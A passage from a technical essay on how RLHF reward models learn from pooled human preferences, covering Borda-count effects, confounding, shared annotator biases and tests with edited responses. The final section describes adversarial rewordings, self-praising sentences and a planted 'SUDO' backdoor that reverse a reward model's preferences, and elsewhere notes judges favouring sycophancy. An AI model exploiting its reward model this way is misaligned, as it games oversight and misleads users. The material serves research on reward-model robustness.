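| High-income | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 0.8 |

The grant information is worth more on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore learns a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of the other content. In this example everyone picks what they value more, so their choices don't show how much more they value it.

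With more than two responses, the result depends on which others are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of A = average, over all responses B, of P(A preferred to B).

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Suppose 55% of annotators rank a list first, a short paragraph second and a long paragraph third. The other 45% rank the short paragraph first, the long one second and the list third.

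| Response | Wins against list | Wins against short paragraph | Wins against long paragraph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Short paragraph | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Long paragraph | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

The short paragraph gets the highest score, although 55% of people prefer the list to it. Without the long paragraph in the data, the list would score higher than the short paragraph. So when a reward model's slope for lists differs between datasets, the cause may be a different mix of responses, even if the annotators have the same tastes.

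Annotators could also exploit this rule. If the people who like lists pretended to rank the short paragraph last, it would win only 45% of its comparisons and the list would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooling gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. An analyst comparing groups would then be measuring strategic misreporting as well as actual preferences.

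#### Confident scores on divisive pairs

Pooling should at least make a reward model less confident about divisive pairs, since the best-fitting margin follows the odds of people's choices. Taking a majority vote first removes the information about how divided people were.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a reward model trained to predict averaged helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2. The average gap between its predicted ratings for two responses was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than for ties. A developer therefore can't rely on small gaps to find the pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues report that training on individual labels instead of combined ones didn't solve the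 problem.

A reward model can instead predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without indicating which objective each label came from. It predicted more uncertainty where the two objectives conflicted. Such a model can help an analyst find comparisons with hidden context when the dataset has no annotator records, though the analyst still has to work out what the context is.

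### When annotators write their own prompts

When people write the prompts they judge, a trait such as medical expertise can affect both which responses they see and which ones they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this *confounding*. It can make groups with identical tastes appear to differ. Suppose experts and lay users both have a slope for detail of 0.8 on technical questions and 0.2 on everyday ones. If 90% of the experts' questions are technical, their overall slope is about 0.74. If only 10% of the lay users' questions are technical, theirs is about 0.26. The invariance test would flag this large difference, even though it comes entirely from the questions each group asks.

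Comparing the groups separately on technical and everyday questions would remove the difference. But this works only if both groups ask some questions of each kind, a condition known as *overlap*. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require that every combination of prompt and response features has some chance of occurring in every group:

0 < P(prompt features, response features | group) < 1.

If experts never ask everyday questions, the data can't show how they would judge the answers.

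#### An experiment with two objectives

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as overlap disappears, using the extended version of Anthropic's data that Siththaranjan and colleagues made. They imagined two groups of annotators, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, with each group mostly writing its own type of prompt. The parameter ρ is the share of comparisons in which the prompt type matches the annotator's objective. Prompt type and objective are unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always match at ρ = 1, as in the original data.

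They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ running from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. On each set they trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the annotator's objective but not the prompt type:

- The *base* model takes the objective as an extra input.
- The *multihead* model turns each prompt and response into a shared internal representation, then uses a separate scoring layer for each objective.
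- The *adversarial* model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training changes the representation to make this guess harder, so that it carries less information about the prompt type.

The test used new comparisons of both kinds:

| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
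| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1, all three models do only slightly better than guessing on mismatched comparisons. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because it has the same mix of prompts and objectives as the training data. The adversarial model's accuracy on such a test set would rise from 65.0% at ρ = 0.5 to 68.4% at ρ = 1, even though its accuracy on mismatched comparisons fell sharply.

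The adversarial model does best on mismatched comparisons at every value of ρ except 1, where it does worst. At ρ = 1, no training comparison shows how someone focused on helpfulness would judge answers to a harmful request. Many different rules therefore fit the data equally well, and a better design can't identify the right one. Making one in ten training comparisons mismatched raises the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons by more than five points. A developer collecting data may therefore gain more from deliberately swapping a few prompts than from a new architecture.

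The experiment is somewhat artificial, since the mismatched labels are synthetic and developers usually don't know each annotator's objective.

### Giving every group the same pairs

The direct remedy is to show the same prompts and responses to every group. To see why this works, write d for the difference in a measured feature and u for everything else about a pair that affects the choice. For group 1, the log-odds of picking response A are β₁d + u₁, and for group 2 they are β₂d + u₂. Subtracting one from the other for the same pair gives

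difference between groups = (β₁ − β₂)d + (u₁ − u₂).

When both groups judge the same pairs, anything unmeasured that they value equally cancels out, including most effects of the prompt. Unmeasured qualities that only one group cares about, such as technical terms, remain. If the groups judge different pairs, u₁ and u₂ describe different texts, so nothing has to cancel.

If labelling every pair several times costs too much, the analyst can give each group its own random sample from one pool. The groups then see the same kinds of pair on average, but the comparison is less precise. Little public data was collected in either way. In Community Alignment, annotators began from a prewritten prompt in about 2% of conversations, or roughly 360 of the 17,800 in its balanced English subset. That is too few to estimate separate slopes for many groups.

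A drawback of shared prompts is that annotators have to guess what a stranger wanted. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied. A short note from the person who wrote the prompt, who knows which reading is right, would help the other annotators. A shared set also has to suit everyone who judges it, which may rule out the specialised questions on which experts and lay users differ most.

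Model judges are the easiest group to include, because a developer can run them on pairs that people have already labelled. If the judge has a length slope of 0.6 and people have one of 0.2 on the same pairs, the prompts can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that model judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, which penalises systems that refuse an unsafe request or ask the user to clarify an unclear one. The analyst should use several judges from different developers to avoid mistaking one judge's tendencies for those of model judges in general.

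### Traces of the collection process

A reward model can also pick up differences that come from how a project collected its data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them in PRISM and the balanced English subset of Community Alignment. They trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset, so that each comparison appeared in 20 of them and was absent from five. They then calculated, for each comparison,

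memorisation = P(correct ranking when trained on it) − P(correct ranking when not trained on it).

A high value means the model ranks the pair correctly only after seeing its label. Verhoeven and colleagues kept all of each user's comparisons together when they split the data. Otherwise, a model could have learned a user's tastes from one conversation and appeared to generalise well to the next.

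To find out which comparisons the models memorise, they trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation score from 84 measured features and the datasets' own records. It explained 39% of the variation in this score in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. They then estimated how much each type of information contributed to the predictions.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model wrote each response. The reward models did not receive the names of the 21 language models, but could detect their styles. They gave higher scores to responses from language models that users usually liked, and had to memorise cases where a less popular one won. They also favoured longer and more complex responses in new pairs, and memorised the exceptions.

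Better language models write better answers on average, so a model's style is a reasonable guide to quality. But it misleads when a weak model answers well or another model imitates the popular style. PRISM can be used to check for this problem. In the first turn of a conversation, the responses usually come from different models, while in later turns they all come from the model that won the first. If a feature's slope is large in first turns but near zero in later ones, the feature may have been a proxy for which model wrote the response. The check is imperfect because later turns also have different prompts and more similar responses.

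All the responses in Community Alignment come from one language model, so the model's identity can't matter there. The strongest predictor of memorisation was how clearly people preferred one response to the other, followed by information about the user. The reward models did much worse on new comparisons from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or topics, but almost all the less-educated users had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education.

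Education and recruitment wave therefore divide the users in almost the same way. Only about 2% of the users (about 15 people) had at most a secondary education and came from the first wave, too few to separate the two effects. The same problem may affect Movva and colleagues' finding that the slope for lists varies with education, since they used the same dataset.

Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models memorise this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. Noisier labels are another possible explanation, because a model can learn a random label only by memorising it. If the second wave chose more carelessly, its comparisons would show poor held-out accuracy and high memorisation, as these do. Fitting a separate scale for each wave would help distinguish noise from taste.

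These results are associations, and each estimate for a held-out comparison comes from only five training runs. They still give developers good reason to test reward models on people and response models that were absent from training, as Verhoeven and colleagues recommend. With Community Alignment, a developer could train on the first wave and test on the second.

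## Shortcuts that are the same in every environment

An invariance test can't detect a constant shortcut, and more data wouldn't help, because the labels don't contain the missing information.

### Why no comparison can reveal a shared bias

Suppose annotators in environment e compare responses A and B, and their log-odds of picking A are

q + (b + cₑ)ℓ.

Here q is how much better A is than B by the intended value, and ℓ is the difference in length. The bias towards length has two parts: b is the same in every environment, and cₑ is specific to environment e. Now define a new intended value that absorbs the shared bias, q′ = q + bℓ, and set the shared bias to zero. The log-odds become

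q′ + (0 + cₑ)ℓ = q + bℓ + cₑℓ = q + (b + cₑ)ℓ.

This is what we started with, for every pair in every environment. Annotators who judge by q and share a bias b therefore produce the same labels as annotators who judge by q′ and share no bias, so comparing environments cannot distinguish the two groups.

Bullets aside, if 57% of annotators pick the longer of the two egg answers, the answers may be equally good and the annotators may have a bias of 0.3 per 100 words. Or the extra 100 words may really be worth 0.3, and the annotators are judging correctly. The first explanation is more plausible because the extra words include the history of the egg timer. But we know that only from reading the answers, since the labels fit both explanations equally well.

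The same substitution works for flattery, formatting or any other property of a prompt and response, as long as nobody has measured q. If the intended value is correctness alone and the analyst has an answer key, q can't absorb the bias and the analyst can estimate b. But if the intended value also includes clarity, which nobody has measured, a length slope that remains after controlling for correctness could reflect either clarity or bias.

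A reward model that fits these labels perfectly also passes the residual test. If the bias is entirely shared, the model's margin is q + bℓ, which equals the annotators' log-odds, so c is 0 in every environment.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this result for individual annotators. They give each annotator a separate bias towards responses with some attribute, such as a signature that suggests the writer's gender. As long as shared comparisons link all the annotators, the votes determine how any two annotators' biases differ, but not the average bias. The same is true of groups. Suppose three groups have the length slopes in the second column below, per 100 words:

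| Group | Observed slope | Bias if extra length is worth 0 | Bias if it is worth 0.2 | Bias if it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

The differences between groups are the same in all three bias columns. Any one of the groups could be the unbiased one, or all of them could be biased.

The choice between these columns matters once a developer trains a policy. Ferrara and colleagues show that moving an amount c from the shared bias into the reward changes no predicted vote, but multiplies the policy's odds of producing a response with the attribute, rather than the same response without it, by e^(c/β). β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With c = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the odds rise about twentyfold.

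### Biases that annotators share

Confident writing is a likely source of shared bias because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by having language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text, and another marked its errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

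The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. In texts where the models sounded unsure, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary texts, although the researchers found fewer. The researchers don't claim that their own labels were free of bias, but the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' changed with tone, which is good evidence that tone affected the crowdworkers.

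Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence because good answers may tend to be more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine the direction of the effect.

Asking the same people to rate accuracy separately doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Hosking and colleagues paired some responses with the wrong prompt. Annotators rightly marked these down for relevance, but also for factual errors, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the more specific judgement. An analyst who used such ratings to hold accuracy fixed would underestimate the slope for tone, just as graders who overrate long answers hide part of the slope for length.

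Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that they are right. If five people all miss the same confidently stated error, they agree perfectly. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, warns that common biases in human reasoning may mislead every annotator of an item. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to quality control by people and AI systems together. When reviewers share a persistent bias, further reviews of a label tend to repeat the same judgement whether or not the label is correct.

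Length may be another shortcut that is the same in every environment. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that annotators in several separate preference-collection projects tended to pick the longer response. It also notes that model judges favour verbose answers, but not in the same way as people do. Adding model judges as another annotator group could therefore reveal a difference in length slopes but still miss any preference for length that they share with people.

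A shortcut can cause this problem even if its strength varies between environments. If length slopes range from 0.2 to 0.5, the test detects the variation, but a developer who removes only the variation could still be left with a slope of 0.2 everywhere.

### Interfaces, instructions and response models

Some constant shortcuts come from the way a project collects its data. Suppose every annotator uses a website that displays text between double asterisks as bold. Bold text may then have the same positive slope in every prompt pool and annotator group. But users of an app that displays the raw asterisks might dislike the same responses.

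Page layout can also affect annotators' judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that annotators may systematically favour the response on the left. Randomising the positions prevents this habit from favouring any kind of response, but has no effect on habits that concern the text itself. *Bridging the Gap* describes how annotators who see one text at a time may fail to think of better alternatives and rate the text too highly.

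Instructions can have a similar effect. If a project tells all its annotators to choose the more thorough answer, they may reward length equally on every topic. Analysts can look for such effects by randomly assigning some annotators to a different interface or different instructions. If the two interfaces produce different results, the developer can trust those from the interface that matches what users will see. A difference between instructions shows that the wording matters, but the developer still has to decide which wording describes the intended value.

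The models that write the responses can create a constant shortcut even when annotators have no bias. Suppose annotators care only about correctness and pick the correct answer 80% of the time. All the responses come from one family of language models, whose correct answers tend to be longer. If the correct answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs in every pool, the longer answer always wins 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An analyst who hasn't measured correctness would see a stable preference for length, and a reward model could learn to score length instead of correctness.

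A second family of models could expose the mistake. If its correct answers are the longer ones in only 40% of pairs, the longer answer wins 44% of the time, and length fails the invariance test. Real models do differ in such traits. Hosking and colleagues found that responses from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2 13B at the same rated quality. Splitting a dataset by response model, as well as by prompt source, is therefore an easy check.

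### Working conditions that affect everyone

Annotators may also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper proposes a hypothesis, a simple model with illustrative numbers, a procedure for auditing language models, and a plan for a pilot study, but it reports no data.

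In the model, p₀ is the probability that an unstrained annotator picks the comforting response, f is the share of labels that annotators give under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the probability. The overall probability is then

p₀ + fδ.

If strain affects 20% of the labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing the comforting response, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in its favor. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores the comforting response about 0.12 higher than it otherwise would. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift.

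The shift would occur even if annotators' states were independent. If the states are correlated, the data also contain less information than their size suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators.

Held-out labels wouldn't expose the bias if they come from the same annotators. Timestamps might, because an analyst could use them to compare labels from the start and end of a session, or from before and after a run of disturbing prompts. Strain would then vary between environments. But if annotators are already strained when the session starts, the comparison would show only the effect of any additional strain.

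The hypothesis predicts the strongest effect on prompts about distress and little effect on neutral questions. The slope for comfort would then differ between prompt pools, and an invariance test could detect the difference. The difference wouldn't show that strain was the cause, because annotators in a normal state may also want more comfort in answers about grief than about tax.

Most of the public evidence on strain that the paper cites comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it is about ranking responses. The pilot study would use three public versions of one language model to check whether the proposed measures of comforting language are reliable, but even a successful pilot wouldn't show that strain had affected anyone's labels. Testing that directly requires either records of individual annotators over time, which companies don't usually publish, or an experiment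 that varies annotators' working conditions.

### Features that never differ within a pair

Annotators' choices give information only about differences between two responses. If every response in a dataset opens with "Great question!", the opening cancels out of every comparison, so its human slope can't be estimated. In the theorem by Ferrara and colleagues, this appears as an arbitrary extra term in the reward, which doesn't change the fit to the votes as long as it is the same for both responses in each compared pair.

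The reward model still gives some score to the opening. Training on these pairs doesn't determine that score, so it depends on the model's earlier training and on chance. This does no harm while every response has the opening, but once a policy produces some responses without it, the reward model may favour one kind for no good reason.

The problem is milder when the responses differ in a feature, but only rarely. If a yes-or-no feature differs in only 1% of pairs, the analyst needs about 40,000 comparisons per pool for a standard error of 0.1. The annotator's choices can also vary too little. If an annotator always picks the response with the feature when only one response has it, the best-fitting bias is infinite.

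It therefore helps to report how many pairs in each pool differ in each feature. Researchers can add missing differences by collecting responses from new models or, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does, by editing responses.

### Features tied to quality everywhere

A feature may differ between the two responses in many pairs and still be impossible to separate from quality. If the more accurate answer is always the more confident one, annotators who care about accuracy make the same choices as annotators who care about confidence.

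Strong but imperfect correlations are more common. In the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and following instructions across training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. The reward models were small neural networks that received Llama 3 8B's embeddings of the texts, but not the ratings used to produce the labels.

The test with a negative correlation used only *conflicting* pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Only conflicting pairs show how to weigh the two qualities against each other, because a response that is better on both wins under any positive weights. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

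1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The second column below comes from this formula, so it is only approximate for the real ratings. The third repeats the accuracies from the experiment for comparison:

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on conflicting pairs falls from 64.5% to 57.8% as the informative pairs become scarcer. This 6.7-point fall is the effect of the correlation. The whole gap between conflicting and ordinary test pairs would overstate that effect, because conflicting pairs are harder to judge even with no correlation in training. Their two differences partly cancel out, and accuracy on them was already almost five points lower than on ordinary pairs.

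Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this problem as statistical rather than fundamental, because some conflicting pairs remain even at a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited data, a model could still learn the right weights. In a regression with two features, separating them takes about 5 times as many comparisons at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0, and about 50 times as many at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, no amount of data can separate them.

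An invariance test can't detect a shortcut if the correlation is equally strong in every pool, because a reward model can learn the same wrong weights in each one. The residual test could find the error in principle, but it relies on the same scarce pairs that go against the correlation. A pool in which the correlation is weak or negative would help both the test and the training.

Sometimes the nature of the task makes a shortcut correlate with the quality being judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a complete answer often needs elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. Collecting more prompts about tax law, for example, is unlikely to yield many complete ten-word explanations.

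### Whether more varied environments solve the problem

One could reply that these are failures of data collection, and that with enough variety every shortcut would change its slope somewhere. There is something to this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that data from several environments may allow researchers to identify the causes of preference under weaker assumptions than their own. How much variety helps depends on where the shortcut comes from:

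| Source of the problem | What more variety can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One family of response models | New models can break the link between the feature and quality | Little, if the analyst also measures quality |
| Feature never differs within a pair | New or edited responses make its slope measurable | Whether the feature deserves reward |
| Feature tied to quality in the data | A pool with conflicting pairs separates the two | Which of the two belongs to the intended value |
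| Common interface or instructions | Random assignment shows their effect | Which instructions describe the intended value |
| Shared working conditions | Labels from rested and strained annotators show the effect of strain | Any bias that rested annotators also have |
| Bias that all annotators share | Nothing | The whole bias |

The last row follows from the proof, which holds for any number of environments. If a new group lacked the bias, the bias would no longer be shared, but the analyst would still need a reason to trust that group over the others.

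This is a special case of a more general problem in inferring what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that any behaviour is compatible with any goals, given a suitable account of the person's irrationality. To prove this, they suppose that the person would act the same way whatever they wanted. They add that observing the person in many environments doesn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity.

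Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person who pursues some goals sensibly is about as simple to describe as one who has the opposite goals and acts against them. Simplicity might even favour the wrong answer in the equation for preferences, because leaving out the shared bias removes a term.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, considered a stronger assumption, that people have the same biases in all sufficiently similar tasks. They found that this doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because someone who achieves the best result by one standard in every task also achieves the worst result by the opposite standard.

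Two proposed assumptions could help. The first is that people are close to optimal at getting what they want. For preference data, this rules out annotators who consistently choose the worse answer, but it helps much less with a length bias of 0.3, because annotators with a mild bias and those with none both choose well most of the time. The second assumption is more useful here: the researcher already knows what people want in some of the tasks.

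### Using outside information

A developer can supply the missing information by deciding how the model should behave. Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The developer can keep an attribute as common as it was in the model's responses before training, or set a target, such as equal numbers of signatures from men and women. They call the choice "a normative decision", which the labels don't determine.

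They tested the first option with 60 simulated annotators who had a known average bias towards certain signatures. Ordinary direct preference optimisation raised the probability of the favoured signature from an even split to 0.96. Their method, which estimates the annotators' biases during training, removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With the real annotators of MultiPref, it removed about half the increase in length. These results show that the method can largely keep an attribute at its original rate, but not that the original rate was right. If longer answers were better for readers, the method would remove some of that improvement too.

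An answer key provides more direct evidence. Suppose correctness is the whole intended value, and annotators compare pairs of equally correct answers that differ by 100 words. Then q is zero, so any consistent preference for the longer answer is bias. With a bias of 0.3, roughly 350 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If annotators can't always tell which answers are correct, other differences between the answers might mislead them, so the pairs should otherwise be as similar as possible.

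The result applies most clearly to the kind of prompt the analyst tested. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use different rules of thumb. A length bias measured on trivia questions may not hold for letters of condolence, which have no single correct answer.

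## Checking with edited responses and with optimised policies

Pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length are rare in ordinary data, but a developer can make them by editing. The developer changes one feature of a response, leaves the rest alone, and scores both versions with the reward model. This directly tests counterfactual invariance, which means that changing the feature never changes the score. The developer can also optimise a policy against the reward model and examine what the policy writes. Either check can expose a shortcut that is constant across environments, which comparing environments can't do.

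### Padding an answer

A reward model with the same length slope in every prompt pool, say 0.5 per 100 words, passes an invariance test. But if a developer pads the ten-word answer about boiling an egg with 100 words that only repeat it, the score rises by 0.5, which makes the shortcut obvious.

The proof that labels can't reveal a shared bias doesn't apply here, because the developer supplies something the labels lack, namely the judgement that repetition adds no value. That judgement could be wrong for other edits. Here are three ways to add 100 words, with invented score changes for two reward models:

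| Added text | Effect on usefulness | Model that rewards length | Model that rewards usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same advice, repeated | None | +0.5 | 0 |
| The history of the egg timer | None, or slightly worse | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| How egg size and altitude affect the time | Better | +0.5 | +0.6 |

A developer who tried only the third edit would see both scores rise by about the same amount and couldn't tell the models apart. Trying several kinds of padding distinguishes them, but somebody has to fill in the "effect on usefulness" column, and people may disagree. For example, someone who likes kitchen history might think the second edit improves the answer.

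Edits can also test features that never differ within a training pair, such as an opening that every response shares. The developer deletes the opening and rescores the responses. The individual score changes matter as well as their average, because opposite changes can cancel out.

The developer has to show annotators the same edited pairs to find out which answers they would choose, because the score change doesn't show this. If they also prefer the padded answer, the reward model may have learned that preference from them.

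### Rewriting twice

Developers usually use a language model to edit the responses, and it rarely changes just one thing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instructed GPT-4o to make the response longer and change nothing else. In one of its sample pairs, the original says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds information and jargon as well as length.

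A rewriting model may also fix spelling mistakes or replace the original phrasing with its own. Suppose a short answer with a typing error scores 1.0, and the model's longer version scores 2.0. Some of that increase may come from the corrected error. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a protocol that Reber and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with this by rewriting twice. The model first lengthens the answer, then shortens the result, and the developer compares the two rewrites:

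effect of length = score of the longer rewrite − score of the rewrite shortened again.

If the shortened version scores 1.5, the estimated effect of length is 0.5. The other 0.5 came from rewriting, and this effect cancels out because both versions went through the rewriting model.

The correction works only for side effects that are the same in both directions. If lengthening always adds facts and shortening always removes them, the difference between the rewrites still includes the value of those facts. RATE therefore wouldn't fix the exercise example. The developer has to read some pairs, or measure their other features, to check what the edit changed.

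The instructions used to edit responses also matter. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lists the same prompt for removing list structure as for removing flattery. This may just be a copying error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, some of the supposedly unstructured answers may have kept their lists.

### Five features judged by models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied this method to length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

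The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so that responses could agree with it. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, which call for specific answers.

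They then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, known as Skywork. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human preference. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority preferred the response with more of the feature. The last column gives the average share of annotators who sided with the majority, leaving out ties and three-way splits:

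| Feature | Reward models | Human majority | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | 81% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 72% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | 86% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly lower than people | About 50% | 74% |

The models prefer longer, vaguer and more technical answers far more often than people do. Their preference for lists matches people's, so it would be a shortcut only if people were wrong to like the lists.

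The researchers also measured how often a model disagreed with the human majority about the same pair. The disagreement rate was 39.4% across all five features, ranging from about 13% for lists to over 50% for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, a model that chose the technical version as often as the reward models did, but at random, would disagree with people about 49% of the time. So the reward models were apparently no better than chance at telling when jargon helps.

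The disagreement rate is harder to interpret for length and sycophancy, because annotators agreed no more than they would have by chance. Three people flipping coins would have an average agreement of 75%, or a little less if they sometimes declared a tie. The majority choice for any single pair is therefore mostly noise, and the 41% disagreement on sycophancy may be weak evidence about the models. The overall rates are more reliable, and the 26-point gap for length is too large to be sampling error.

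The clearest agreement was on vagueness, but the researchers did that labelling themselves because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was about, which may have affected their choices.

They also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human annotators with these judges could therefore add a preference for flattery that people don't share.

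#### The link to training data

The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data to see where the models' preferences came from. Annotators had chosen the response structured as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the response containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to reward both features.

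On the edited pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward model's choice was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. The researchers conclude that models amplify small imbalances in their training data. This is plausible, especially for jargon, where a slight majority in the data goes with a large gap between models and people. But they didn't train models on data with and without the imbalance, so the evidence is correlational.

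People's preferences also changed when a feature was isolated. They liked structure more and jargon less in the edited pairs than in the training data. Jargon may have done well in the training data because it often came with expert answers. If so, a human slope from ordinary comparisons would overstate jargon's appeal.

### Length and hedging in newer models

Fein and colleagues used an answer key to hold quality fixed. They tested three later-generation Skywork models, one model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model.

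To test length, they had a language model attempt each of a set of school maths problems 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is in its short or long form.

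None of the five did. The OpenAssistant model was no better than chance when both solutions had ordinary lengths, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that solution was long, so it would have scored well on a test where correct answers happened to be long. Several of the newer models made the opposite mistake and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

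This result differs from the 60.1% preference for longer answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but that study used earlier Skywork data and general questions. A bias measured on one generation of models or one kind of prompt may not appear in another.

Hedging shows why the effect of an edit on the intended value can depend on the response. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers with known correctness. They argue that a good reward model should rank the versions in this order:

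1. Correct and direct
2. Correct but hedged
3. Wrong but hedged
4. Wrong and direct

Adding the hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. All five models instead scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, but the hedged answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

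Fein and colleagues also found biases towards sycophantic answers and related to the order in which answers appear.

### Rewording that reverses a preference

The edits described so far test features that somebody had already thought of. Another approach is to look for any rewording that reverses the reward model's preference but not people's. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls such a reversal *preference instability* and tries three ways of producing it.

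The first is paraphrasing. A program finds the words that most affect each response's score, and GPT-4o replaces them with close equivalents. The program repeats this until the reward model changes its preference. In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The reward model prefers a response suggesting breathing exercises to one saying it is glad the user enjoys drinking, but reverses its preference after the rewording.

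The search continues until it succeeds, so it shows that harmful rewordings exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text. It is still relevant to training because policy optimisation is also a search for high-scoring wording. The paraphrases also need human checks. In the alcohol example, the better response now opens with "Wow", which some readers might find too flippant for the subject.

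The second method adds a sentence to each response, warning that the better one may be harmful or misleading and assuring the reader that the worse one is helpful and safe. This reversed a reward model's preference between two dates for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. A reward model whose scores depend on such labels is easy to exploit, because a policy can learn to praise its own answers. But the warning has some meaning, and a reader who couldn't check the date might reasonably trust that answer less.

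The third method uses a *backdoor*, which someone plants by tampering with the training data. A single word in the prompt, such as "SUDO", then reverses the model's preference. Backdoors don't come from annotators' habits, and comparing ordinary prompt pools would miss one because the trigger word never appears in them. An edit reveals the backdoor only if the developer happens to try the right word.

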